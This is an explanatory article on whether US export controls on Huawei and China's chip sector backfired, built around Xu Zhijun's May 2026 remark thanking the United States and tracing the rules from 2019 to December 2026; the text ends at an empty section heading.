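# Huawei's thanks to the United States: did sanctions strengthen China's chip industry?

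## What Xu Zhijun said in May 2026

In late May 2026 Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu in English), Huawei's rotating chairman, told Chinese journalists that China's industry would not have done what it had done if the United States had not forced it to. He then thanked the United States. Huawei, a Chinese company based in Shenzhen, makes telecommunications equipment, phones and computers and designs many of the chips inside them. Since May 2019 it has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled American goods without a licence. Technology sites around the world repeated Xu's remark because people have disagreed since the restrictions began about whether export controls (government rules against selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence) hold China's chip industry back or build it up.

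The fullest English version of Xu's remarks is in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. Xu said that if the United States had not forced the country, its companies and its industry, "we wouldn't have done something like this". Xu also thanked the United States "for enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", and added that the momentum was now very good and that everyone recognised and supported the work.

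Accounts differ on what the journalists asked. Tom's Hardware reports that someone asked how Huawei had come up with LogicFolding, a method of designing one circuit across two bonded layers of silicon, which the company had unveiled a few days before. An anonymous blog post, *How Huawei Transformed US Pressures into a Semiconductor Growth Engine* (2026), says that Xu was asked whether he was satisfied with Huawei's progress in chips, and that he began by conceding that competitors had done the same thing a decade ago. The blog is a weak source, but TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*, which credits a post on the Chinese messaging service Weixin, gives a similar account. It reports that Xu was "not elated" about Huawei's chip production because the company is some years behind.

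If the blog and TechRadar have the context right, "something like this" refers to all the work of designing and making advanced chips inside China, which a company free to order from the best factories in Taiwan had little commercial reason to take on. It can hardly refer to LogicFolding, because Huawei presents that as new and Xu was describing something rivals did ten years ago.

### The date and the Chinese wording

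He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, presented LogicFolding at an academic conference on Monday 25 May. By Friday 29 May, Tom's Hardware had reported Xu's thanks, crediting the website Huawei Central. On Sunday 31 May, two Chinese outlets that cover the chip trade, Jiwei and SemiInsights, published interviews with Xu, and Huawei confirmed to the state broadcaster CGTN that both were genuine. CGTN's report on the interviews does not quote the thanks, and they came out two days too late to be the English-language sites' source. Xu may have met several outlets together, with each publishing on its own day, but that is a guess. Huawei's confirmation therefore doesn't establish where the quote comes from. Still, the Chinese and English versions of it agree so closely that the occasion is more in doubt than whether Xu said it.

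The two versions differ in one verb, with "wouldn't have done" in Tom's Hardware and "wouldn't have been able to do" in TechRadar. The second wording spread. *Huawei CEO thanks US for sanctions* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) used it on 5 June and also misidentified Xu as Huawei's chief executive. "Wouldn't have done" is about motive, and could be true even if the industry had the ability all along but no reason to use it. "Wouldn't have been able to do" means that the ability itself came from American pressure.

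The Chinese wording supports the first. 凤凰网科技's *韬定律* (2026), a 3 June article on the technology channel of the news site ifeng, gives the sentence without quotation marks, so the editors may have tidied it. It does name the same country, company and industry as the English versions. The key words are 不可能要干一件这样的事. 不可能 means "impossible" or "no way", 要 means "want to" or "be going to", and the rest means "do a thing like this". A natural translation would be "there is no way we would have set out to do such a thing". A speaker who meant ability would more likely have used 能 ("can") before the verb. TechRadar's version probably came from translating 不可能 literally as "impossible".

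But Xu does bring up ability in the next sentence, thanking the United States for making China's chip supply chain 能够真正成长起来, "able to truly grow up". The remark therefore contains two claims of quite different strength. The first is that nobody in China would have started this work without compulsion. Huawei is a good witness to that, at least for itself, because a company generally knows why it changed its plans. The second is that the compulsion caused a whole industry to grow. Xu can say what Huawei ordered and from whom, but has no special authority on how hundreds of other firms would have fared if the United States had left them alone.

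### Who was speaking, and in what setting

Headlines call Xu "chairman", which overstates his post. Since 2018, a small group of Huawei's deputy chairs has taken six-month turns as rotating chairman, who leads the board and its executive committee during that term. The chairman of the board is a different person, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder, remains chief executive.

Xu has been at Huawei long enough to compare the years before and after 2019. In November 2026 he wrote an article for the American magazine TIME, which the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) translated in *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026). Xu joined Huawei in August 1993, when it had 600 employees, more than 200 of them development engineers. From 2005 he chaired the committee that reviewed all of Huawei's product investments, and in 2011 he became a rotating chief executive, under an earlier form of the rotating chairmanship.

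In May 2026, President Trump visited China, and Chinese state television showed footage from inside Huawei's chip laboratory. Then He Tingbo, in a rare public appearance, gave the conference talk and proposed what Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law, or He's Law, which would measure progress in chips by how much faster signals travel as well as by how small the transistors are. Xu gave the interviews to promote this idea. "We are simply providing a path we have already verified," he told SemiInsights, according to CGTN.

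Some of Xu's remarks to reporters were less triumphant than the headlines. According to 凤凰网科技, he recalled that when the restrictions began in 2019, a number of companies waited in Shanghai for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, to collapse so that they could hire its engineers. Huawei set up an internal task force and planned to name it Ganjiang, after a swordsmith of Chinese legend. Ren proposed Moye, the name of the swordsmith's wife, because He Tingbo is a woman. 凤凰网科技 also reports Xu saying that Huawei might never catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips, if it only followed the same path. He said Huawei's own method might make up for a lag of three generations, or perhaps more.

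### What Xu and Ren said at other times

In 2021 Xu complained that the American restrictions had damaged trust in the global supply chain, and in 2023 he said that China had to drop its illusions and use its own chips at scale. In the May 2026 interviews he repeated the 2023 message almost word for word, saying that competition between nations is unavoidable and that what remains is to "abandon illusions", rely on oneself and work hard (放弃幻想，自力更生，艰苦奋斗). His thanks to the United States was new, but it doesn't contradict his 2021 complaint. Buyers who can no longer count on a foreign supplier have a reason to pay for a domestic one, so the loss of trust is the most obvious way the restrictions could have led to the growth he welcomed.

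Xu's article in TIME is harder to reconcile with the remark. It traces Huawei's technology to three decades of spending on research and to a management system that IBM's consultants helped to install, for fees of nearly $600 million between 1997 and 2006. Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips, came out of a research organisation formed in 2011, which took up artificial intelligence in 2016, three years before the United States added Huawei to the Entity List. Huawei was therefore designing its own chips well before anybody forced it to. On Xu's own evidence, the pressure had the narrower effect of changing where those chips could be made and with whose machines.

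In the autumn, Xu returned to the subject at a press meeting during Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai. 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* reports his view that China must become fully independent in chips and the entire supply chain behind them, and that it one day will. According to the same report, Xu also admitted that the manufacturing processes available in China still limit each individual Huawei chip.

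Ren's thanks came last and were the most pointed. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview that Ren gave The New York Times in October and that the paper published on 26 November. "Pass on our thanks to him," Ren said of President Trump. He also asked the reporters to pass on the story of the "Trump Corridor", a gilded hallway at headquarters that Huawei executives have named after Trump, whose first administration tried to cut the company off. Ren said that the crackdown had made Huawei "a company of our own country". Two days before publication, a federal jury in New York had convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud. Huawei called the verdicts baseless.

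Ren's message adds little evidence. It shows that by the end of 2026 Huawei's leaders were happy to thank the United States publicly, and to joke about it to an American newspaper. Ren and Xu lead a company that profits when Chinese customers believe domestic chips are the future, and that loses nothing by telling Washington its policy has backfired.

### Who designs chips and who makes them

The "semiconductor industry chain" Xu spoke of is a long line of firms, and the American restrictions affect some of them far more than others. A chip is a piece of silicon covered with tiny electrical switches called transistors. The chips in a modern smartphone contain more than 15 billion transistors, according to 赛迪智库's *2025年美国半导体产业现状* (2025), a Chinese edition of the US industry association's yearly report.

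Engineers draw the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory then builds them on a wafer, a round slice of silicon. Lithography machines project the pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch material away or deposit new material, and the factory repeats these steps for many layers. Finally a packaging firm cuts up the wafer and mounts each chip so that it can connect to the rest of a device. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it working.

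Some companies both design and manufacture chips. In *优秀芯片企业的信用特征与优势*, 王 and 张 (2024) sorted 23 large chip firms for a credit-rating agency. Thirteen do both, including Intel and the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix. Six, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, only design chips. Three are foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, and one only packages chips.

| Step | Leading firms outside China | Chinese firms |
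|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | Empyrean |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Qualcomm, AMD | HiSilicon (Huawei) |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung | SMIC, Hua Hong |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Naura |
| Packaging | Amkor | JCET, Tongfu |

Foundries sell their manufacturing by "node", or process generation, with 7 nanometres (nm) followed by 5 nm and then 3 nm. The number once matched a length on the chip, but it no longer does. A smaller number still means that more transistors fit in the same area, which usually makes a chip faster or lets it do the same work with less electricity. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

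Each smaller node requires finer printing. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength can draw finer lines in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The Standard's *Huawei bets on speed over shrinking transistors to sidestep US chip sanctions* reports that China has been unable to import them since 2019.

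TOP创新区研究院's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026) compares the chip industry to a building. Packaging and older-node manufacturing fill the basement and the lowest floors, which have the most space and earn the least per square metre. Advanced foundries and memory are above them, and chip design is higher still. The top floor has three closed rooms: AI processor architecture, EDA software, and lithography and etching machines. The firms in those rooms can halt everyone below by refusing to sell. China has built the largest lower floors in the world but is still mostly absent from the top, although its etching-machine makers have begun to get in.

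Two figures in the same article seem to conflict because they measure different things. The $240 billion that China's chip industry took in during 2025 combines the revenues of designers, factories and packagers, so one chip can be counted several times. Chinese companies' share of world chip sales, about 6 percent against 53 percent for North American companies, includes only chip sales and is based on where the seller is from.

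The revenue series also provides a rough first check on Xu's claim about growth. Revenue rose from a little under $50 billion in 2013 to $128 billion in 2020, or slightly more than 14 percent a year, and then grew about 13 percent a year over the next five years. The industry as a whole therefore grew no faster in the second period, when the restrictions on Huawei's suppliers were tightest. These totals can't show what the money bought, so if Xu is right that the industry only now began to "truly" grow, the change must be in what Chinese firms can make and whom they sell it to.

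Huawei's role in chipmaking is design. Its HiSilicon unit designs the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and the Ascend chips in its AI computers. HiSilicon relied on TSMC to make its most advanced products until American rules ended that arrangement in 2020. Huawei's main manufacturing partner is now SMIC, China's largest foundry. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put Huawei and SMIC's combined manufacturing capability about five years behind TSMC's.

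## What the US restrictions cut off

The US restrictions on Huawei first covered goods from the United States. In 2020 they spread to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, and since 2022 they have covered China as a whole. US officials gave a different reason at almost every step. Huawei's thanks imply that the policy backfired, and judging that requires knowing what officials wanted from it.

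### The Entity List, May 2019

Before May 2019, Huawei bought chips from American firms such as Qualcomm, Intel and Micron, sold phones with Google's apps, and used American software to design its own chips. On 16 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List.

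The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence to send these companies any item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). The regulations cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, as well as foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. Officials were to review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave a good reason not to.

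Huawei lost the automatic right to buy American parts, and its new phones came without Google's apps, which hurt sales far more abroad than in China. It could still get chips from TSMC, because a chip made in Taiwan to a HiSilicon design usually contained too little American content for the regulations to apply.

The bureau's stated reason was a federal indictment in Brooklyn, unrelated to chips, that accused Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services without a licence and of deceiving the officials who enforce the Iran sanctions. That case led to the trade-secrets and bank-fraud verdicts of 24 November 2026, when the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts and acquitted it of racketeering (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The jury did not rule on chip controls. Huawei plans to appeal the convictions,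 and *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) gives September 2027 as the expected sentencing date.

### A Huawei phone chip made in Taiwan

A year after the listing, US officials complained that Huawei had found a way around it. In a Commerce Department press release of May 2020, *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that Huawei had stepped up its efforts to undermine the restrictions "through an indigenization effort", but that this effort still depended on American technology. Ross meant that Huawei was replacing American chips with chips it had designed itself. Overseas foundries still made those chips with American equipment.

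The department therefore went after the foundries, by means of the foreign direct product rule. In its older form, this rule let the United States control some foreign-made goods if they were the direct result of sensitive American technology. The version published in the Federal Register (2020) added a new test written for Huawei. The processor in a Huawei phone shows how it works:

1. HiSilicon's engineers in China design the processor. HiSilicon is on the Entity List, and its entry now carries a footnote that brings it under the new test.
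2. HiSilicon sends the design to TSMC. TSMC's factory in Taiwan contains machines that are themselves products of American technology or software. A single such machine is enough, provided that the factory needs it to make the chip to specification. Testing equipment counts.
3. The finished processor therefore comes from a factory that relies on American technology, and it also comes from a Huawei design. When both are true, the chip can fall under American regulations even if it has no American parts inside.
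4. TSMC knows that the processor is going to Huawei. That knowledge completes the test, and TSMC now needs a licence from Washington to send a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer.

Switching to design software from another country would not have helped HiSilicon, because the rule applied to chips made from its designs whether or not the designs themselves were subject to American regulations. A separate clause covered designs that Huawei had produced with controlled American software.

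TSMC could in theory have escaped the rule by building a production line without American equipment. When an analyst asked about this on TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), management said that advancing the technology that way would be extremely difficult and that TSMC was not trying to do so. The rule was effective because practically every other advanced foundry also depended on American equipment.

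The rule took effect on 15 May 2020. TSMC could finish chips already in production if they left Taiwan by midnight on 14 September. In July, TSMC told analysts that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since May and did not plan to ship it any wafers after the deadline. One of the analysts expected shipments to Huawei to be unusually high until then, which suggests that Huawei was stocking up. TSMC later confirmed that it had shipped nothing to Huawei after 15 September, Che reported in the South China Morning Post.

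Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, according to China Economic Review. Even so, TSMC still expected its revenue to grow by more than 20 percent in 2020, because other customers were taking up the capacity Huawei left. Huawei had no comparable alternative. (In 2024 a research firm found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI chip, as Fortune (2024) reported, though Huawei said that it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules came in.)

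The May rule left a large gap because it covered only chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other foreign companies. On 17 August 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to those chips as well. A foreign-made chip based on American software or technology now needed a licence if it was to go into anything that Huawei made, bought or ordered. The department also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, many of them cloud-computing units, and let a temporary licence for some dealings with Huawei expire.

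The official aim in August was to restrict foreign chips in the same way as comparable American ones. Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020), a law firm's client note, describes this as stopping Huawei from buying abroad the chips it could no longer get others to make for it. Ross added a political reason, saying Huawei sought advanced chips to serve the Chinese Communist Party's goals.

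The aim in these statements was to restrict Huawei's access to American technology, whether direct or through a foreign factory, not to stop China from building a chip industry with its own tools. Ross's complaint supports part of Xu's account, because it shows that Huawei was already moving away from American suppliers within a year of the listing. But Huawei responded to the first restrictions by having more of its own designs made abroad. It had to find a manufacturer inside China only after it lost access to TSMC.

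### What this cost Huawei, and how far it recovered

Huawei reported shipping more than 240 million phones in 2019. Its annual reports show what happened next to the revenue of its consumer business, which sells mostly phones but also tablets, watches and laptops.

| Year | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Consumer business (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 467.3 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 482.9 |
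| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 214.5 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 251.5 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 339.0 |

The Entity List alone didn't shrink Huawei. Its revenue rose in 2020, helped by stockpiled chips and loyal Chinese buyers. In 2021, the first full year without TSMC, total revenue fell by 29 percent and consumer revenue by half. The consumer business accounted for about 94 percent of the total decline.

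Part of that decline came from losing the revenue of Honor, the cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020. The restrictions were still responsible for that loss, since Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer secure enough components for it. But because the table includes this loss, it overstates how many customers stopped buying the phones that Huawei continued to sell.

Washington also licensed Qualcomm to sell Huawei phone processors for 4G, the older generation of mobile networks. Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of 5G network equipment, could hardly sell any 5G phones for about three years. In 2024, Washington revoked some of the remaining licences.

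By 2024, Huawei's total revenue was within 4 percent of its 2020 peak. Its consumer business was still 30 percent below its own peak, even after Huawei returned to 5G phones in 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. Everything else Huawei sells, from network equipment to cloud services, brought in about 28 percent more than in 2020. The company's recovery therefore came largely from growth in its other businesses.

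Huawei kept spending on research throughout and now spends more than $27 billion a year, according to the New York Times interview with Ren that Stan summarises. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as its American rival Nvidia.

### Controls on the whole country, 2022 to 2024

Until late August 2022, a Chinese company that wasn't on a US blacklist could buy Nvidia's best AI chips, and most did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia held nearly 95 percent of the Chinese AI chip market when President Biden took office in 2021, according to Deutsche Welle's Chinese service (2025). Chinese foundries and memory makers could also order most American chipmaking machines.

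On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China. The measures of 7 October 2022 replaced such orders to individual companies with general rules for the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) added powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to the list of goods that need a licence for China. The bureau also extended the foreign direct product rule to these chips, so even a Chinese AI company with no connection to Huawei could no longer have a sufficiently powerful chip made in Taiwan.

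For machines, the bureau used the destination factory as the test. An exporter needed a licence to supply a factory in China that made any of these products:

- processors and other logic chips at 14 or 16 nm or below, if they used transistors with a raised, three-dimensional structure
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how closely the lines sit, of 18 nm or less
- storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 or more layers

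The bureau reviewed licence applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial, and those for foreign multinationals' factories in China case by case. From 12 October, American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced production at these sites, so a factory could lose both the engineers who serviced its machines and the right to buy new ones. The bureau also required licences for parts and materials for making chipmaking machines in China.

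Factories making older chips fell outside these thresholds and could generally keep buying machines. This was deliberate, but many of the same machines can make both older and newer chips, so enforcement depended on what a factory did with a machine after delivery.

The bureau justified the restrictions on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. Unlike in the 2019 and 2020 statements about Huawei, it named China's ability to "manufacture certain high-end chips" as a target. If Chinese factories now make such chips in useful quantities, that is evidence that the policy is falling short of a stated aim, which Huawei's survival is not.

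The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed and sold versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same calculating speed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped the connection test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", meaning performance relative to the chip's area. Without the density limit, a company could have divided a restricted chip into several smaller ones that each stayed within the performance limit.

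The same package extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they took delivery. It gave foundries warning signs that a customer's design might be a restricted AI chip. It also covered more kinds of chipmaking machine and put two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List. Officials said they wanted to close loopholes and keep China from getting chips "critical for military advantage". They exempted chips for consumer products.

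By the end of 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security was concentrating on the supply chain behind Chinese chips. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it said the rules of 2 December were meant to "further impair" China's capability to make advanced chips for weapons, AI and advanced computing. Kharon reported that the new controls covered 24 more types of chipmaking machine and three types of software tool. They also covered high-bandwidth memory, so Chinese designers of AI chips lost normal access to a part they had been buying from South Korea.

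The bureau also added 140 companies to the Entity List. Silicon UK's *US Announces New Export Controls On China’s Chip Sector* names Naura, Piotech and ACM Research as some of the largest. Naura and Piotech make the machines that Chinese foundries hoped would replace American ones. According to MeriTalk, Matthew Axelrod, who was in charge of enforcement, told reporters that the listings were meant to stop Chinese companies from using American technology "to indigenously produce advanced semiconductors".

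Axelrod's wording comes closest to a direct test of Xu's claim, though it is open to interpretation. The restrictions have failed in their stated purpose if a Chinese foundry makes an advanced chip on imported American machines. A foundry that made the same chip entirely on Chinese machines would not, strictly speaking, have used American technology, but it is hard to imagine any US official calling that a success.

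### Changes of direction since 2025

The second Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license AI chip exports worldwide according to tiers of countries. It also warned companies that month against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*, explains the legal argument, which continues the 2020 rule: if Huawei designed and produced Ascend chips with American technology and without a licence, using one could itself be a violation.

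Earlier measures had limited what Huawei could obtain, but under this one its customers could face penalties including prison, fines and the loss of export rights. The first version of the warning applied to the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world". The department soon removed those words and said it was only alerting industry to a risk. Its stated policy was to share American AI technology with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. Beijing called the guidance bullying and threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry it out.

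American policy on selling chips to China also moved back and forth. After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another reduced-performance chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and booked $4.5 billion for that quarter. That summer the administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

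In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 is a full-strength chip from the generation before Nvidia's best at the time, and is several times as powerful as the H20. The Commerce Department put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. The government collects its share through a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Trump presented the decision as good for American jobs and the country's lead in AI, a very different purpose from the one officials gave in 2022. The number of H200s China receives also depends on Beijing, which has set its own limits on buying Nvidia's chips.

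The latest rule restricts remote access to chips outside China. Previously, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia chips could still rent computing time on thousands of them in, for example, Malaysia. The US government filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

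According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold, a small part of a modern AI data centre. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites, because it adds together data centres that run as one network.

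The rule also requires licences for sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule makes it harder for foundries to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, whose status had been unresolved for 18 months.

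### What is in force in December 2026

Huawei is still on the Entity List and subject to the 2020 foreign direct product rule. Any foundry that relies on American equipment therefore needs a licence to make phone or AI chips for Huawei, and any foreign company needs one to sell it ready-made chips based on American technology.

The controls on China as a whole also remain. Advanced chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory and the strongest AI chips need licences, and Chinese-owned factories can expect a refusal if they apply for machines to make advanced chips. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for AI chips, and Morrison Foerster does not list the H200 policy among the changes. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The government is taking public comments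 on the rule until 19 January, so some details may still change.

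## How lost imports became orders for Chinese suppliers

The usual explanation for how American pressure could help Chinese chipmakers starts with their lack of customers. A phone maker that can buy a proven American chip gains little from trying an unproven Chinese one. A foundry has even less reason to try an unproven machine, because one fault can ruin wafers after weeks of processing. Without customers, a Chinese supplier can't find the many faults that appear only in daily use.

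But a customer that fears losing its foreign supplier needs a second source, even a worse one, so it places a trial order and reports the faults. If the supplier fixes them, the customer buys more, and the revenue pays for research on the next version.

Cao Bin, who heads the investment firm 高信资本 (Gaoxin Capital), told ifeng's finance channel, 凤凰网财经, in August 2026 that Chinese companies had been making chips all along, but the big device makers would not test them, use them or help to improve them. He said the blockade forced Xiaomi, Huawei, Lenovo and the drone maker DJI to find an alternative, because a ban could have put them out of business.

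Cao gave as much credit to the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's section for technology companies. He said that when a chip company could be worth 10 or 20 billion yuan when it went public, capital poured in without anyone having to call for it. The STAR Market opened in July 2019, two months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, so timing alone can't show which had more effect. China's leaders had announced the market in November 2018, so it wasn't a response to Huawei being put on the list. Cao has an interest in praising the market, because investment firms profit when technology companies go public at high prices.

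Evidence from inside the industry supports his point about customers. *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the founder of SMIC and the head of AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching machines, were still urging Chinese factories to try domestic machines on working production lines. After seven years of restrictions, some factories were evidently still unwilling to take that risk.

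Yu Zongqiang is chairman and chief technology officer of 东方晶源 (Dongfang Jingyuan), which makes inspection machines and software for chip factories. 凤凰网财经 asked Yu in June whether the blockade had helped, given that buyers in an open market would all choose the best product. He called it painful in the short term and good in the long term. He said a person left in a desert will look for water, then grow food, and will try everything to stay alive, but this comparison leaves out the people who die. Yu also benefits from the blockade, because he sells to factories that can no longer freely buy American machines.

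A dispute at the chipmaker Nexperia shows how quickly a supply cut-off can redirect orders. In October 2025, the Dutch government intervened in the Chinese-owned company, and weeks later Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its plant in China. "We had orders, clients and trust — but no wafers to process," John Chang, who runs the Chinese business, recalled in China Daily's *Chipmaker's turnaround shows resilience* (2026). Within 11 months, the Chinese business had found local wafer suppliers and was approaching fully local production. It also moved to larger wafers and says it now updates products in 9 to 12 months, down from 36.

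These are the company's own claims, made at a product launch and published by a state newspaper. Also, Nexperia makes simple components, which Chinese factories could already produce. The case shows that lost imports can become domestic orders within a year if a domestic supplier exists, but there is often no such supplier for the most advanced chips and machines.

### What repeated orders do to costs

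Repeat orders can also make a supplier cheaper. Economists describe this with a learning curve: every time a producer's cumulative output doubles, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed share. Suppose that the share is 20 percent and that a Chinese machine costs 100 to make at first. After one doubling of output it costs 80, and after two it costs 64. After three doublings, when output has grown eightfold, the cost is down to about 51:

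100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2

The 20 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any Chinese company. Real rates vary between products, and each new design brings new faults, so a supplier has to relearn some things with every generation.

Under this rule, a newcomer's first orders lower its unit cost the most. Going from 10 machines to 80 lowers the unit cost by the same percentage as going from 1,000 to 8,000. If a few customers switch to a small Chinese company because they are afraid of losing their American supplier, they can therefore greatly reduce the Chinese company's unit cost, while the American supplier's costs barely change.

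Nvidia, an extreme example, assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in its forecast for the quarter that ended in July 2026. Its data-centre revenue that quarter still rose 117 percent from a year earlier, to $89.0 billion (NVIDIA, 2026).

Customers may have to wait a long time for Chinese machines to match foreign prices. By the same arithmetic, if a foreign machine costs 60 and the Chinese one 100, the Chinese supplier must increase its cumulative output almost fivefold to match that price. It will take longer if the foreign supplier's costs are falling too. Until then, the customer, the supplier's investors or the state must cover the difference.

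Under the rule, a supplier learns as much from an order that Beijing demanded as from one that US sanctions caused. Evidence that Chinese suppliers improved because they had more orders is therefore not by itself evidence for Xu's claim.

### What Beijing added

The Chinese state has put large sums into the chip industry since 2019. Its national chip investment fund, set up in 2014 and known in the industry as the Big Fund, raised a second round of about 204 billion yuan in October 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan in May 2024. The fund buys shares in foundries, memory makers and toolmakers, so it can keep a supplier in business until orders arrive.

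Beijing has also created orders directly. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, describes it pushing government agencies and companies to adopt domestic AI chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. A month later, it reported that an unpublished rule required chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of their machines would be Chinese, though officials made exceptions for advanced production lines. Such a rule leads factories to buy Chinese machines even if they aren't worried about US export controls.

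Beijing's role is clearest in its treatment of Nvidia. Nvidia expected large orders for the H20 after Washington agreed in the summer of 2025 to license it, but sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, the reasons were geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

In January 2026, just as Washington opened the way for sales of the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents the chip was not permitted. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had still not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies need official permission even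 for Nvidia chips that comply with American rules. In November, Nvidia again left Chinese data-centre chips out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia's H200 is the closest thing to a test of whether demand for Chinese AI chips comes only from American restrictions. If it did, Huawei should have lost orders to Nvidia once Washington relaxed them. Beijing prevented that, and by 2026 it was protecting Huawei's AI chips from a competitor that the United States was willing to let sell in China.

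Xu could fairly answer that Washington had caused this too. He told reporters in the autumn of 2026 that China cannot remain at the mercy of others who offer it a chip one day and refuse the next. According to 界面新闻, he said a somewhat less advanced chip was better than constant worry. Beijing had watched the United States restrict the H20, release it and then offer a better chip, so it had good reason to doubt that the H200 would stay available.

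The American controls therefore contributed to Beijing's policy, but probably weren't its only cause. China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry well before 2019, and the controls gave them a respectable reason to promote one. It's hard to say how much of the customs policy comes from fear of Washington and how much from ordinary protectionism. Xu didn't mention Beijing's contribution when thanking the United States.

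### Nvidia's share of the market

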